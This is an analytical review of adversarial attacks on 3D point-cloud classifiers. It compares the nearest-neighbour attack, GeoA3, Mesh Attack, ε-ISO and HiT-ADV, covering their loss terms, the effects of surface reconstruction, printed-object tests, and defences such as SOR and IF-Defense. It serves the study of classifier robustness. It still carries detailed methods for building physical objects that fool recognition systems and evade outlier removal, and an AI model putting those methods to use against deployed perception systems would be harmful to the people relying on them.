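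Before an adversarial point cloud can be printed, someone has to rebuild a surface from it. The printed object then has to be scanned, and either the rebuilding or the scanning can undo the attack.

### Moving a point along the surface or away from it

Suppose an attack moves a point on a flat table top from (0, 0, 0) to (0.03, 0.04, 0.02), where the third coordinate is height. The horizontal part of the movement, (0.03, 0.04, 0), slides the point 0.05 along the table, which changes which points represent the table but not its shape. The vertical part, (0, 0, 0.02), lifts the point off the table, and only this part changes the object's shape.

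The choice of points can affect a classifier's output even when the shape stays the same. PointNet turns each point into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position across all points, so a small set of critical points determines the output. An attack can change the output by moving those points along the surface, but a scanner that later records the object will probably put points back in the gaps.

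Wen, Lin and colleagues draw this distinction in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019). They note that resampling the original surface in the ordinary way would defeat an attack that only rearranges points on it. They mention an attack by Liu, Yu and Su (2019) that repeatedly puts the moved points back onto the original mesh, so printing the result would produce an unaltered copy of the object.

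Lifting a point off the surface changes the shape, but a single lifted point is hard to print. On a 10 cm sphere, 1,024 evenly spread points lie about 5.5 mm apart, and surface reconstruction has to estimate the shape between them. It can run the surface through the lifted point, which creates a spike that may be too thin or rough to print well, or it can treat the point as noise and flatten it, which removes the attack.

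### The nearest-neighbour attack

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, tried to move points in such a way that they would still form a printable surface. They attacked PointNet++, a successor to PointNet that also examines groups of nearby points. For an original cloud $x$ and an altered cloud $x'$, their attack minimises

$$f(x') + 5\,D_C(x', x) + 3\,D_K(x')$$

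The term $f$ measures how far the score of the attacker's chosen class is below the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once the chosen class's raw score is 15 above that highest score. $D_C$ is the Chamfer distance, here the average squared distance from each altered point to the closest original one. $D_K$, which the attack is named after, averages the squared distances from each point to its nearest neighbours and adds a penalty if that average exceeds a threshold. The penalty is therefore large for a lone point far from the others and small for a group of points that move together.

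At each step the program passes a different random subset of the points to the classifier, so the attack can't depend on every point being present. It also keeps points from moving into the object, where a scanner could not detect them, by either cancelling the movement or keeping only the part along the surface. However, sampling new points erases the movement that the second option keeps.

The test objects came from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of 40 kinds of object. Tsai and colleagues chose 20 models from each of six classes, using only models that the classifier recognised and whose surfaces could be rebuilt correctly from the unaltered points. The second condition made the test easier because it excluded objects that reconstruction would have spoiled even if their points had not been altered.

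The researchers rebuilt the surfaces with Poisson reconstruction, which fits one closed surface to a set of points and their normals (arrows that point straight out of the surface). They gave each moved point the average normal of the original points nearest to it. These normals still described the original surface, so they probably pulled the rebuilt one back towards it.

They then chose new points from each rebuilt surface, either by taking the surface points closest to the attacker's altered points or by taking points at random. The table gives success rates averaged over the six classes for the version of PointNet++ that takes 1,024 points as input. In each trial, the model classified one of 16 random subsets of an object's points.

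| Attacker's goal | Altered points, no surface | Rebuilt surface, closest points | Rebuilt surface, random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 99.9% | 95.3% | 50.2% |
| The second most likely class | 97.2% | 92.1% | 46.8% |
| A random class | 71.7% | 60.8% | 6.8% |

The two middle columns differ mainly in whether there is a surface, and the rates fall by only 5 to 11 percentage points between them. Switching from the closest points to random ones lowers the rates by a further 45 to 54 percentage points. Most of the adversarial effect therefore depended on where the points lay on the new surface rather than on the surface itself. Tsai and colleagues likewise suggest that their attack relies on points in particular regions or on an uneven distribution. A scanner samples a printed object without reference to the attacker's points, so the last column is the best guide to how a print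 would perform.

The table also shows that, before reconstruction, the attack was nearly perfect only for the two easier goals. With a random target class, the success rate was 95% for aeroplanes but 16% for bottles. After reconstruction and random sampling, when any wrong class counted as a success, the attack succeeded in 92.5% of bottle trials and 15.6% of monitor trials. A denser sample also weakened the attack. On the version of PointNet++ that reads 2,048 points, the average success rate for any wrong class was about 31%.

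The team printed ten objects on a FlashForge filament printer, scanned them, and drew 50,000 points from each scan. Seven still fooled the classifier. Failures were most common for complex objects, where the scanner missed many points, and for bowls and cups, whose inner surfaces it could not record properly. The researchers don't explain how they picked the ten objects. These were probably among the better designs, because the success rate is well above what random sampling gave in simulation.

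### GeoA3 and movement along the normals

Wen and colleagues approached the same problem by describing what a plausible surface looks like. Their Geometry-Aware Adversarial Attack (GeoA3) has two versions, which later papers tend to treat as one. The basic version produces an adversarial point cloud, while the extended version, Geo+A3-IterNormPro, tries to produce an adversarial surface.

Both versions push the classifier towards a chosen class and penalise three kinds of change. The Chamfer distance limits the average movement, this time measured in both directions between the clouds. The Hausdorff distance is the movement of the single worst point, which an average over 1,024 points would hide. The third penalty compares local curvature, which the program estimates at a point $p$ as

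$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q}\left|\left\langle \frac{q-p}{\lVert q-p\rVert},\; n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

where the sum runs over the $k = 16$ nearest neighbours $q$ and $n_p$ is the normal. On a flat surface every neighbour lies at a right angle to the normal, so $\kappa$ is 0. If the point rises as far above the surface as its neighbours are away sideways, every direction makes a 45° angle with the normal and $\kappa$ jumps to 0.71.

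The penalty is the squared difference between $\kappa$ at each altered point and $\kappa$ at the closest original point. A table can keep its sharp edge because the original has one, but a new spike in the middle of the top adds a large penalty. A later attack applied this idea to meshes.

The extended version adds a penalty on uneven spacing, meant to stop the attack from working just by rearranging points. For a small ball around each point, the penalty multiplies two factors. The first is $(m-\bar m)^2/\bar m$, where $m$ is the number of points in the ball and $\bar m$ is the number an even distribution would give, so a ball that should hold 20 points but holds 30 gets a value of 5. The second measures how irregular the gaps between the points in the ball are. A ball with exactly the expected number of points therefore gets no penalty, even if the points are bunched together.

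The extended version also projects movements onto the normals. After each step, the program finds the original point closest to each altered point and keeps only the part of the movement that runs along that original point's normal:

$$p' = p + \langle \Delta, n_p\rangle\, n_p$$

Here $\Delta$ is the movement away from $p$, and $n_p$ has length 1. In the table-top example, the projection removes the slide of 0.05 and leaves the lift of 0.02. The rule in the nearest-neighbour attack, by contrast, sometimes kept only the slide. The projection can still allow some rearrangement, because if a point slides more than halfway to its neighbour, that neighbour becomes its closest original point. The projection then places the point above the neighbour instead of returning it to where it began. The spacing penalty should discourage such pile-ups.

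The basic version of GeoA3 made PointNet output the chosen label in 100% of trials in its main test, which used 250 objects from ten classes. Wen and colleagues ran the resampled-mesh test on the extended version. They used every object in the ModelNet40 test set that the classifier recognised, gave each one a random target class, and rebuilt the surface with Points2Surf, a neural network trained to reconstruct surfaces. They then classified each object from new points on the rebuilt mesh, counting each object as one trial.

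The extended version succeeded in 19.65% of trials on PointNet, 11.20% on PointNet++ and 8.24% on DGCNN. Under the same procedure, the nearest-neighbour attack reached 14.78%, 6.24% and 4.17%. Moving points along the normals came with a gain of four to five percentage points, but at least four in five designs still failed before printing. The nearest-neighbour attack's 6.24% on PointNet++ is close to the 6.8% from Tsai and colleagues' own results for random targets on that network. The two teams used different objects and different reconstruction software, so it is less likely that one unsuitable program explains the low success rates.

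Wen and colleagues made 15 objects on a resin printer and scanned them, and 11 still fooled PointNet. All 15 designs had already passed the resampled-mesh test, so 11 in 15 is the success rate for printing and scanning only, not for the whole method.

### Reconstruction still produces faulty meshes

Reconstruction software has improved since 2020, but turning points into a printable surface is still unreliable. *Filmsticking++* (2026) describes the main difficulty as a trade-off between two families of methods. Some fit a smooth function to the points and take the surface where the function equals zero. This surface is closed almost automatically, but it may not pass through the original points. Others connect the points directly, which keeps their positions, but few of these methods guarantee a closed mesh. On one test shape, one method of the second kind left 132 edges with an open side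 and 183 non-manifold edges, where three or more faces meet and the software can't tell inside from outside.

The first family may smooth away an attacker's changes to the points, and the second may keep them in a mesh that will not slice properly.

In *PrintAnything*, Hong, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how rebuilding a surface from points affects the print. They drew 30,000 points from each object in a large collection of printable models, rebuilt the surfaces with three methods, and passed the meshes to a standard slicer. They compared the results with those of their own method, which skips the mesh and computes the printer's commands from the points. In the table, the distance is the two-way Chamfer distance from the true shape, and the layer score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the filled area of each layer matches the correct one.

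| Method | Distance from true shape (lower is better) | Layer score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson reconstruction | 0.088 | 0.587 |
| DWG (2025) | 0.062 | 0.496 |
| MeshAnything | 0.157 | 0.356 |
| PrintAnything, without a mesh | 0.047 | 0.677 |

DWG came closer to the true shape than Poisson reconstruction but had a lower layer score. So a mesh can be close to the true shape and still slice poorly, and a resampled-mesh test would miss this because it doesn't involve slicing. Hong and colleagues found holes and inverted faces even in meshes built from dense, clean points on simple flat surfaces, and found that Poisson reconstruction often smooths away thin parts. They don't report how often a print failed outright. Their point clouds had no normals, which makes the task harder than it was for Tsai and colleagues.

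Meshes generated by neural networks have related faults. *Mesh-Pro* (2026) used a ray-casting test to count broken meshes. At the middle of its three thresholds, 78% of meshes from MeshAnythingV2 were broken, compared with 81% from DeepMesh, 98% from FastMesh and 7% from its own generator. Depending on the threshold, the rate for MeshAnythingV2 ranges from 62% to 94%. *Mesh-Pro* is about models for computer games, which need not be printable.

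*MeshCarve* (2026) counted faulty edges instead. Most generators that build a mesh one face at a time produced less than 7% non-manifold edges. That is still a lot for a printer, because a closed mesh with 8,000 triangles has 12,000 edges, and 7% of those would be 840 faults. Even the reference meshes, made by human artists, were often open. In one collection, 23% of their edges had a face on only one side.

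Repair is possible but can remove fine detail. *Benchmarking stereo reconstruction for 3D printable Martian terrain models* (2026) describes a procedure that divides the shape into small cubes, wraps a new closed surface around the filled ones and keeps only the largest connected piece. The cubes measure 1/220 of the object's longest side, or about 0.45 mm on a 10 cm object. This would preserve broad bumps but could erase thin spikes. Ordinary repair tools also work best on open meshes. In tests by He and colleagues, MeshLab and Meshmixer fully or partly fixed only models that had not been watertight.

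### Mesh Attack

An attacker can avoid reconstruction by working with a mesh throughout. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this with Mesh Attack, which moves the vertices but leaves the list of triangles unchanged. A watertight mesh therefore stays watertight however the vertices move, though its triangles may still pass through one another.

The classifier reads points, so the program has to draw points from the mesh and then work out how moving a vertex would change them. It picks triangles at random, with larger ones more likely, and places a point in each as a weighted average of the three corners:

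$$p = w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + w_3v_3, \qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=1$$

If the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, lifting the third corner by 1 mm lifts the point by 0.5 mm. The gradient passes back in the same proportions, so the corners receive 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of the point's gradient. The program draws a new set of points at every step, so the optimisation averages over many possible scans, much as expectation over transformation averages over camera views. This keeps the attack from depending on one particular choice of points.

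Three penalties keep the shape smooth. A Chamfer distance between points from the old and new meshes limits the overall change. With this penalty alone, Zhang and colleagues got self-intersections and "flying vertices" that shot away from the surface, so they added two more. One of these, the Laplacian loss, sums the squared distance between each vertex and the average position of its neighbours. If one vertex rises by 0.04 above a flat, evenly meshed area, it adds 0.0016. If its neighbours rise with it, it adds nothing, and only the vertices around the rim of the bulge add to the loss, so broad bulges are penalised much less than spikes.

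The third penalty is the "edge length loss", although its formula contains no length:

$$l_{edge} = \sum_i (\cos\theta_i + 1)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two faces that meet at edge $i$. The penalty for an edge is 0 when the faces lie flat (180°), 1 when they form a right-angled corner, and 4 when one is folded back onto the other. GeoA3 compares curvature with that of the original object, whereas this formula and the Laplacian loss depend only on the new mesh. They therefore penalise a box's original corners as well as new creases, and only the Chamfer term and a limit on each vertex's movement preserve the box's shape.

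In the resampled-mesh test with random target classes, Mesh Attack succeeded in 90.23% of trials on PointNet, 98.03% on PointNet++ and 59.44% on DGCNN. An earlier version of the paper gave 81.43% for DGCNN, so at least that figure depends heavily on the set-up, but even the lower rate is seven times GeoA3's.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because Zhang and colleagues took the figures for the two older attacks from Wen and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning them, and nobody matched the attacks for how much they distort the object. Tang and colleagues later ran all three on PointNet without resampling, counting every wrong class as a success. Mesh Attack was slightly the weakest, succeeding 96.64% of the time, against 99.68% for the nearest-neighbour attack and 100% for GeoA3. Mesh Attack's clouds were also much less regular than GeoA3's, with a curvature deviation of 2.656 against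 0.439. Some of Mesh Attack's strength after resampling probably comes from larger changes to the shape.

Zhang and colleagues tested 250 objects on PointNet with different limits on how far a vertex could move. The millimetre values in the table are based on the assumptions that the meshes fill a ball of radius 1, the usual scaling for ModelNet40, and that the print is 10 cm across.

| Limit on vertex movement | On a 10 cm print | Success rate |
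|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 mm | 5.5% |
| 0.04 | 2 mm | 23.8% |
| 0.06 | 3 mm | 54.4% |
| 0.08 | 4 mm | 74.1% |

The attack hardly worked with movements of 1 mm, which is five layers on a typical filament printer. At 4 mm it usually fooled the classifier, whichever set of points was used, and such a printer can easily reproduce changes of that size. Larger changes are also easier for a person to see, and the researchers advise against going much above 4 mm because vertices start to fly away from the shape.

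The success rate also depended on the quality of the starting mesh. With 8,000 triangles, it was 85.4% for closed, manifold meshes and 57.2% for faulty ones, which are common in ModelNet40. This is probably because the smoothness penalties act through shared edges. Where two parts of a surface touch without sharing vertices, the penalties don't hold them together, and the optimisation can pull them apart. An attacker would have to repair a faulty mesh anyway, because a printer needs a closed one.

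The rate rose from 86.6% with 500 triangles to 96.3% with 2,000, then fell to 85.4% with 8,000 and 46.7% with 32,000, where the shape also deformed in unexpected ways. Zhang and colleagues recommend 2,000 to 8,000 triangles, because a mesh with fewer than 1,000 may be too coarse for a complex object.

Removing only the Chamfer penalty raised the attack's success rate from 85.4% to 96.6%, as expected when a restriction is lifted. Removing only the Laplacian penalty lowered the rate from 85.4% to 74.7%. Smoothness evidently helped the attack, perhaps because vertices that move together shift a whole patch of the surface, and any new set of points will include some from that patch.

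Tests on MeshNet also suggest that Mesh Attack changes the shape itself. Zhang and colleagues gave the altered meshes to this classifier, which takes triangles instead of points as input and was not used in the optimisation. Its accuracy fell from 91.92% to between 25% and 31%, depending on which point-cloud classifier the attack had used. They did not test random bulges of the same size, so part of the fall may be due to distortion in general.

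Finally, the team printed 15 of the designs that had succeeded in the resampled-mesh test, using a filament printer, and scanned them with a handheld scanner. Twelve still fooled PointNet, one more than in the GeoA3 test with a resin printer, but the samples are too small for that difference to be meaningful. Designs that had passed the digital test survived printing about equally well with both methods. The advantage of Mesh Attack is that about 90% of its designs for PointNet pass that test, compared with about 20% of GeoA3's.

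### Smooth shapes and the removal of stray points

The smoothness that makes a shape printable also protects it against statistical outlier removal (SOR), a common defence that deletes stray points before classification. SOR computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes the point if that distance exceeds $\mu + \alpha\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud and $\alpha$ sets the strictness.

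If neighbours are typically 0.10 apart with a standard deviation of 0.02, then $\alpha = 1$ puts the limit at 0.12. A single point that rises 0.15 above a flat area is about 0.18 from its neighbours, so SOR deletes it. If the surface climbs to the same height over ten points, the distance between neighbours grows only to about 0.101, and SOR keeps them all.

Wen and colleagues tested this on PointNet with the basic version of GeoA3. Without a defence, all the attacks in the table succeeded in 100% of trials.

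| Attack | 1% of points deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues (2019), which limits only the distance each point moves | 1.42% | 0.80% | 0.49% |
| Nearest-neighbour attack | 23.84% | 11.12% | 8.12% |
| GeoA3 | 83.47% | 31.58% | 11.71% |
| GeoA3 without the curvature penalty | 53.85% | 5.57% | 2.00% |
| GeoA3 without the Hausdorff penalty | 24.51% | 6.60% | 3.12% |

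Deleting 1% of the points was enough to stop the oldest attack, which must have depended on a few stray points. GeoA3 mostly still worked after that, and its curvature penalty explains much of the difference. But it too had largely failed by the time SOR had deleted a fifth of the points. This fits its poor results after resampling, because the basic version still depends on particular points.

Tsai and colleagues got much better results for their own attack. With SOR at 30 different settings, it produced a random target class in 43% to 69% of trials on PointNet++, compared with 61% without the defence. These figures probably differ from Wen and colleagues' because Tsai and colleagues applied SOR after rebuilding the surface and taking the closest points on it, when reconstruction had already absorbed most of the stray points.

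Mesh Attack samples its points from a smooth surface, so there are almost no stray points for a defence to delete. Zhang and colleagues measured PointNet's accuracy on the altered test set, so a high number in the next table means the defence worked. They took the figures for the two older attacks from the paper that introduced IF-Defense.

| Defence | Xiang and colleagues | Nearest-neighbour attack | Mesh Attack |
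|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 8.51% | 4.27% |
| Deleting random points | 77.47% | 57.41% | 6.54% |
| SOR | 82.81% | 76.63% | 5.73% |
| DUP-Net: SOR, then a network that adds points | 84.56% | 80.31% | 18.90% |
| IF-Defense: rebuilding a clean shape | 86.30% | 86.95% | 65.57% |

SOR restored most of PointNet's accuracy against the older attacks but almost none against Mesh Attack. IF-Defense did much better because it fits a new surface instead of just removing stray points. The new surface resembles the undamaged shapes the defense was trained on, so fitting it can remove a bulge as well as a spike. Even so, PointNet's accuracy against Mesh Attack stayed about 20 percentage points lower than against the other two attacks. The pattern was similar on PointNet++ and another classifier, PointConv. On DGCNN, accuracy with DUP-Net was between 29% and 45% against every attack in the comparison,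 and Mesh Attack had no clear advantage there.

These tests are all digital. The closest to a physical test is by Tsai and colleagues, who applied SOR to scans of the seven prints that had fooled PointNet++. The attack still succeeded in 80.47% of trials, each of which used a random subset of the scanned points. They used the strictest setting, $\alpha = 0$, which deletes every point whose distance to its neighbours is above average. Even a milder setting lowers the classifier's accuracy on unaltered clouds to below 80%, so SOR itself may have caused some of the errors counted as successes.

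## One hundred prints made with a curvature constraint

Mesh Attack's designs usually survived resampling, but some were visibly distorted. In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) tried to get the same success with less distortion. Their ε-isometric attack (ε-ISO) also moves the vertices of a mesh, but its main penalty compares the curvature of the new surface with that of the original, and it prepares the object for rotation differently. They printed 100 objects, compared with 10 or 15 in each of the three earlier tests on point-cloud classifiers.

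### Curvature at a vertex

The Gaussian curvature at a point on a smooth surface is $K = k_1k_2$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ measure how much the surface bends in the directions where it bends most and least. On a ball of radius $r$, both are $1/r$, so $K = 1/r^2$. On a saddle, the surface bends opposite ways in the two directions, so $k_1$ and $k_2$ have opposite signs and $K$ is negative. A cylinder bends around its axis but not along it, so its $K$ is zero, the same as for a flat sheet. This is why paper rolls into a tube without stretching but won't wrap smoothly around a ball. A geometry text from MIT describes Gaussian curvature as a measure of whether a surface is stretched or compressed relative to a flat sheet.

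The triangles of a mesh are flat, so the program works out the curvature at a vertex $v$ from the angles around it:

$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i}{A}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle of triangle $i$ at $v$, and $A$ is the area of the polygon that joins the midpoints of the surrounding triangles.

Suppose six equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 meet at a vertex in a flat area. The six angles of 60° add up to 360°, so $K = 0$. If an attack lifts the vertex by 0.5, each angle shrinks to 53.1° and the sum to 318.8°. The missing 41.2° is 0.72 radians, and dividing by $A = 0.87$ gives $K = 0.83$. The penalty uses the square of the change in $K$, which is 0.69 for this vertex. A lift of 0.1 gives 0.0016, so a bump five times as high has a penalty more than 400 times as large.

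Some changes do not increase the penalty. If the program folds a flat area along a straight line of edges, the angles around each vertex on the fold still add up to 360°. Pushing a bump inwards to make a dent of equal depth leaves the curvature at its tip unchanged, because the angles are the same. The penalty also depends on the size of the triangles. Halving the size of a spike makes its curvature four times as large and its penalty sixteen times as large, so the penalty is stricter where the mesh is fine.

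The full penalty has three terms:

$$R = \lambda_1 \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{v}\big(K(v') - K(v)\big)^2 + \lambda_2 R_{Lap} + \lambda_3 R_{edge}$$

where $v'$ is the new position of vertex $v$ and $n_v$ is the number of vertices. The weights are 1, 0.2 and 0.8. The second and third terms are the Laplacian loss and the edge penalty that Mesh Attack also uses. Miao and colleagues include them to prevent self-intersections, which they believe can stop a mesh from printing. The edge penalty also discourages the folds that Gaussian curvature misses. There is no Chamfer distance, so the curvature term is the only one that compares the new shape with the original.

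### The theorem behind the name

Two surfaces are isometric if a map between them preserves the length of every curve. Miao and colleagues relax this by calling a smooth, reversible map ε-isometric if, for some constant $n$, every short curve of length $s$ ends up with a length between $(1 - n\epsilon)s$ and $(1 + n\epsilon)s$. Their theorem is that a map is ε-isometric if the curvature changes by less than ε at every point, and they use it to justify the curvature penalty.

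The definition sets no limit on $n$, which makes it much weaker than it looks. With ε = 0.01, a map that doubles the size of an object qualifies at $n = 101$, because the upper limit is $2.01s$ and the lower one is below zero. A large enough $n$ also admits any other map whose stretching has a maximum, which includes every smooth map between two closed surfaces. A ball and a smooth figurine of a cat are therefore ε-isometric for every ε, however much their curvatures differ. For closed objects, the theorem's conclusion holds even without its condition on curvature.

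A stricter definition would fix $n$ in advance, so that a smaller ε meant less stretching. Equal curvature would then have to mean equal lengths, and a textbook example rules this out. It compares a horn-shaped surface with a spiral ramp:

$$X(u,v) = (u\cos v,\; u\sin v,\; \log u), \qquad \tilde X(u,v) = (u\cos v,\; u\sin v,\; v)$$

The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Solution of Assignment 5*, from a differential geometry course, shows that the horn and the ramp both have curvature $-1/(1+u^2)^2$ at matching points. A small step has squared length $(1 + 1/u^2)\,du^2 + u^2\,dv^2$ on the horn and $du^2 + (1+u^2)\,dv^2$ on the ramp. One full turn in $v$ measures 6.28 on the horn and 8.89 on the ramp at $u = 1$, and 0.63 and 6.31 at $u = 0.1$. The ratio of ramp to horn grows without limit as $u$ approaches zero, so no constant $n$ works for these surfaces, and the theorem fails even with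 the loose definition. An exercise sheet from the same university credits the example to Manfredo do Carmo's textbook, which Miao and colleagues cite for their own definitions.

Their proof compares points at the same distance and direction from a starting point on each surface. This assumes that the map already preserves those distances, which is much of what the theorem is supposed to prove. The proof also treats curvature as constant around the starting point.

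Gauss proved that a map that preserves lengths also preserves Gaussian curvature. A change in curvature therefore proves that the surface has stretched somewhere, but a surface can also stretch without changing its curvature. A flat table top could become twice as long, or roll up into a gutter, without increasing the curvature term.

In practice, the curvature term discourages new spikes, dents and saddles while allowing corners that the object already had. This helps with printing even without a guarantee about lengths. Miao and colleagues also tried mean curvature, the average of the two principal curvatures, which produced rougher objects in their pictures. They use the theorem to explain the difference, but the pictures support their choice better.

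### Higher success with smaller changes

In the resampled-mesh test, Miao and colleagues used every ModelNet40 test object that the classifier had classified correctly, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier then gave the object the chosen label. ε-ISO succeeded in 98.45% of cases on PointNet, 99.58% on PointNet++ and 84.16% on DGCNN. The corresponding rates for Mesh Attack were 88.10%, 94.79% and 66.79%.

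ε-ISO also changed the shapes less. On PointNet, its curvature difference from the original was 0.0004, against 0.0048 for Mesh Attack, but an attack that minimises this quantity ought to do well on it. The Chamfer distance is better evidence because Mesh Attack limits it directly and ε-ISO doesn't. It was still lower for ε-ISO, at 0.0031 against 0.0054.

The result depends on how the penalties are weighted. For the curvature weight, the paper has only a plot. Success falls quickly as the weight rises above 1, and below 1 both distances from the original grow quickly. For the other two weights there are figures, here as multiples of the value Miao and colleagues chose:

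| Penalty and classifier | Removed | 0.1× | Chosen weight | 5× | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, PointNet | 98.72% | 98.67% | 98.45% | 94.22% | 78.03% | 69.45% |
| Laplacian, DGCNN | 85.13% | 84.82% | 84.16% | 69.76% | 60.48% | 52.46% |
| Edge, PointNet | 99.02% | 98.86% | 98.45% | 89.29% | 78.42% | 63.01% |
| Edge, DGCNN | 87.28% | 86.89% | 84.16% | 65.92% | 56.92% | 42.35% |

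On these networks, each of the two penalties lowers the attack's success rate by at most about three percentage points at the chosen weights. The penalties make the mesh much cleaner, because removing the edge penalty left large areas of self-intersection and lowering the Laplacian weight led to minor ones. Smoothing the mesh further lowers the success rate much more, especially on DGCNN, where twenty times the edge weight halves it.

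Removing the Laplacian loss lowered Mesh Attack's success by about 11 points but raised success slightly here. The curvature term may already make neighbouring vertices move together, as the Laplacian loss does.

### Searching for the worst rotations

Expectation over transformation penalises a failure only if the random sample includes the condition that causes it. If a design fails at one orientation in 36, a batch of ten random orientations will miss that orientation about three times in four, since $(35/36)^{10} \approx 0.75$, and the optimiser then gets no signal to correct the failure.

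Miao and colleagues look for the bad orientations instead, with a method they call maxima over transformation (MaxOT). The loss becomes

$$\max_{T^* \subset T}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \in T^*}\big[L(t(S(M)),\, y^*)\big]$$

where $S(M)$ is a fresh set of points from the mesh $M$, $y^*$ is the chosen label, $T$ contains all the allowed transformations and $T^*$ is a small set of them. The program picks the set on which the attack does worst, then changes the mesh to do better on it. It uses a set because the loss has many separate peaks, and fixing only the highest could leave others nearly as bad.

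The program uses Bayesian optimization to choose where to start searching for each member of the set. It fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the losses computed so far. The model predicts the loss for untried rotations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program starts from the rotation with the largest expected improvement on the highest loss found so far, then follows the gradient towards a higher loss.

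The table shows success rates in simulation when the objects rotate.

| Method | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over random rotations | 76.20% | 74.28% | 65.72% |
| Worst-case search from random starting points | 80.59% | 81.09% | 70.25% |
| Worst-case search with Bayesian optimization | 82.50% | 84.14% | 72.40% |

About two thirds of the gain on each network comes from adding a search, and the rest from choosing better starting points. The average changes to the shapes were almost identical, so greater distortion doesn't explain the gain. Miao and colleagues also call the search more efficient because it needs fewer iterations, but each iteration includes its own search, and they don't compare total computing time.

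Rotation made the task considerably harder for both methods. ε-ISO had succeeded on PointNet in 98.45% of cases without rotation, with a Chamfer distance of 0.0031. When rotation was added, the better of the two methods succeeded in 82.50% of cases with a distance of 0.0074, which means it changed the shapes more than twice as much.

### Fifty objects, each printed twice

Miao and colleagues chose 50 objects at random from the rotation experiment and printed two versions of each, one made by averaging and one by the worst-case search. They printed them on a Stratasys J850 Prime, a material-jetting printer from the same series as the one in the TT3D experiment, and scanned them with an EinScan-SE. The classifier was PointNet.

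| Method | Simulated, with rotation | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 76.20% | 72.36% |
| Worst-case search | 82.50% | 80.12% |

Printing and scanning lowered the attack's success rate by only two to four percentage points. The printed designs were selected at random and should include some that had failed in simulation, so 80.12% is an estimate for the whole method. This makes the test more informative than the earlier ones of GeoA3 and Mesh Attack, which printed only designs that had already fooled the classifier on a computer. If only successful designs were eligible here too, the comparable simulated rate would be 100% and the loss about 20 points, but the paper mentions no such filter.

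The percentages can't be the share of prints that succeeded, because 72.36% of the 50 prints per method would be 36.18 prints. Miao and colleagues never define a trial, but they probably classified each scan many times, perhaps with a new random set of points or a new rotation each time. If every print had the same number of trials, it would take at least 33 per print to produce both percentages. Fifty per print would fit exactly, with 1,809 and 2,003 successes out of 2,500.

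Repeated trials on one scan show how reliably that print fools PointNet, but they add little evidence about other objects. In the extreme case where each print either always or never fools PointNet, there are effectively 50 results per method, and the 95% intervals overlap widely, at roughly 59% to 83% for averaging and 67% to 89% for the worst-case search. Both methods used the same 50 objects, so comparing them object by object could have given a more precise answer, but the paper gives only the two totals, and Miao and colleagues state in its checklist that they did not report error bars. The worst-case search did better in both the prints and the simulation, which is some support for it, but the printed result is weak evidence by itself.

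The published examples show that the chosen labels varied in difficulty. PointNet classified a printed table as a bench and a bed as a stool, and both pairs are fairly close in shape. It also classified a chair as a cup and a tent as a vase.

Miao and colleagues claim that no earlier attack kept its strength in print, because rough surfaces and self-intersections disturb the scanner, but they didn't print any earlier attack. In Mesh Attack's own test, 12 of 15 prints worked. If about 90% of designs pass the resampled-mesh test and 80% of those survive printing, roughly 72% succeed at both steps. That is below 80.12%, but Mesh Attack's figure comes from only 15 prints made on a filament printer, and the printer could explain part of the gap.

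All 100 prints were tested on the network they were designed to fool. In digital tests, designs made for PointNet also fooled PointNet++ in 47.6% of cases and DGCNN in 35.8%. These rates were well below the rate on PointNet itself, but far above those of the nearest-neighbour attack and GeoA3, neither of which exceeded 12%.

### HiT-ADV and deformations in complex areas

A curvature penalty treats a departure from the original shape as equally bad wherever it occurs. Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Hide in Thicket*, argue that people notice a bump on a smooth table top much sooner than a change to an already intricate part. Their attack, HiT-ADV, therefore deforms the intricate parts. They present the idea as an intuition and test it with geometric distances rather than with viewers.

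The program gives each point two scores. One measures how much the point contributes to the correct classification, and the other measures how much the curvature varies among its neighbours. A point on a plain table top has a curvature score near zero, while a point among carved details has a high one. The program scales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them. It then divides the cloud into about 100 overlapping regions, finds the highest-scoring point in each, and keeps the best 50 as centres.

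The attack moves only the centres directly. Every other point moves by a weighted average of the centres' movements, and the weight of a centre at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ sets how far its influence reaches. Suppose two centres have $\sigma = 0.2$, and one moves outwards by 0.04 while the other stays still. A point 0.1 from the moving centre and 0.3 from the other has weights of 0.88 and 0.32, so it moves by $0.04 \times 0.88/1.20$, or about 0.029. Points close together have nearly the same weights, so no point can move very differently from its neighbours. One penalty keeps the movements small and favours wide influence, a second allows narrower deformations where the surface is complex, and a third is the Chamfer distance.

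Lou and colleagues identify three things that strengthen an attack but are lost in printing: stray points, points that slide along the surface without changing its shape, and a favourable orientation. For objects they intend to print, they add points and use MaxOT to search for the worst rigid movement before each optimisation step, then reduce the point cloud to its original size. The attack then depends much less on particular points or on one pose.

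They also reran the two mesh-based attacks, with results very different from those of Miao and colleagues. The table gives success rates on PointNet.

| Attack | Tested by | No defence | Random points deleted | SOR | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh Attack | Miao and colleagues | 93.39% | 87.38% | 89.93% | 78.28% |
| Mesh Attack | Lou and colleagues | 96.64% | 25.67% | 18.01% | 18.46% |
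| ε-ISO | Miao and colleagues | 99.81% | 79.85% | 85.42% | 78.55% |
| ε-ISO | Lou and colleagues | 97.17% | 26.16% | 19.79% | 19.61% |
| HiT-ADV | Lou and colleagues | 100.00% | 84.95% | 87.86% | 72.27% |

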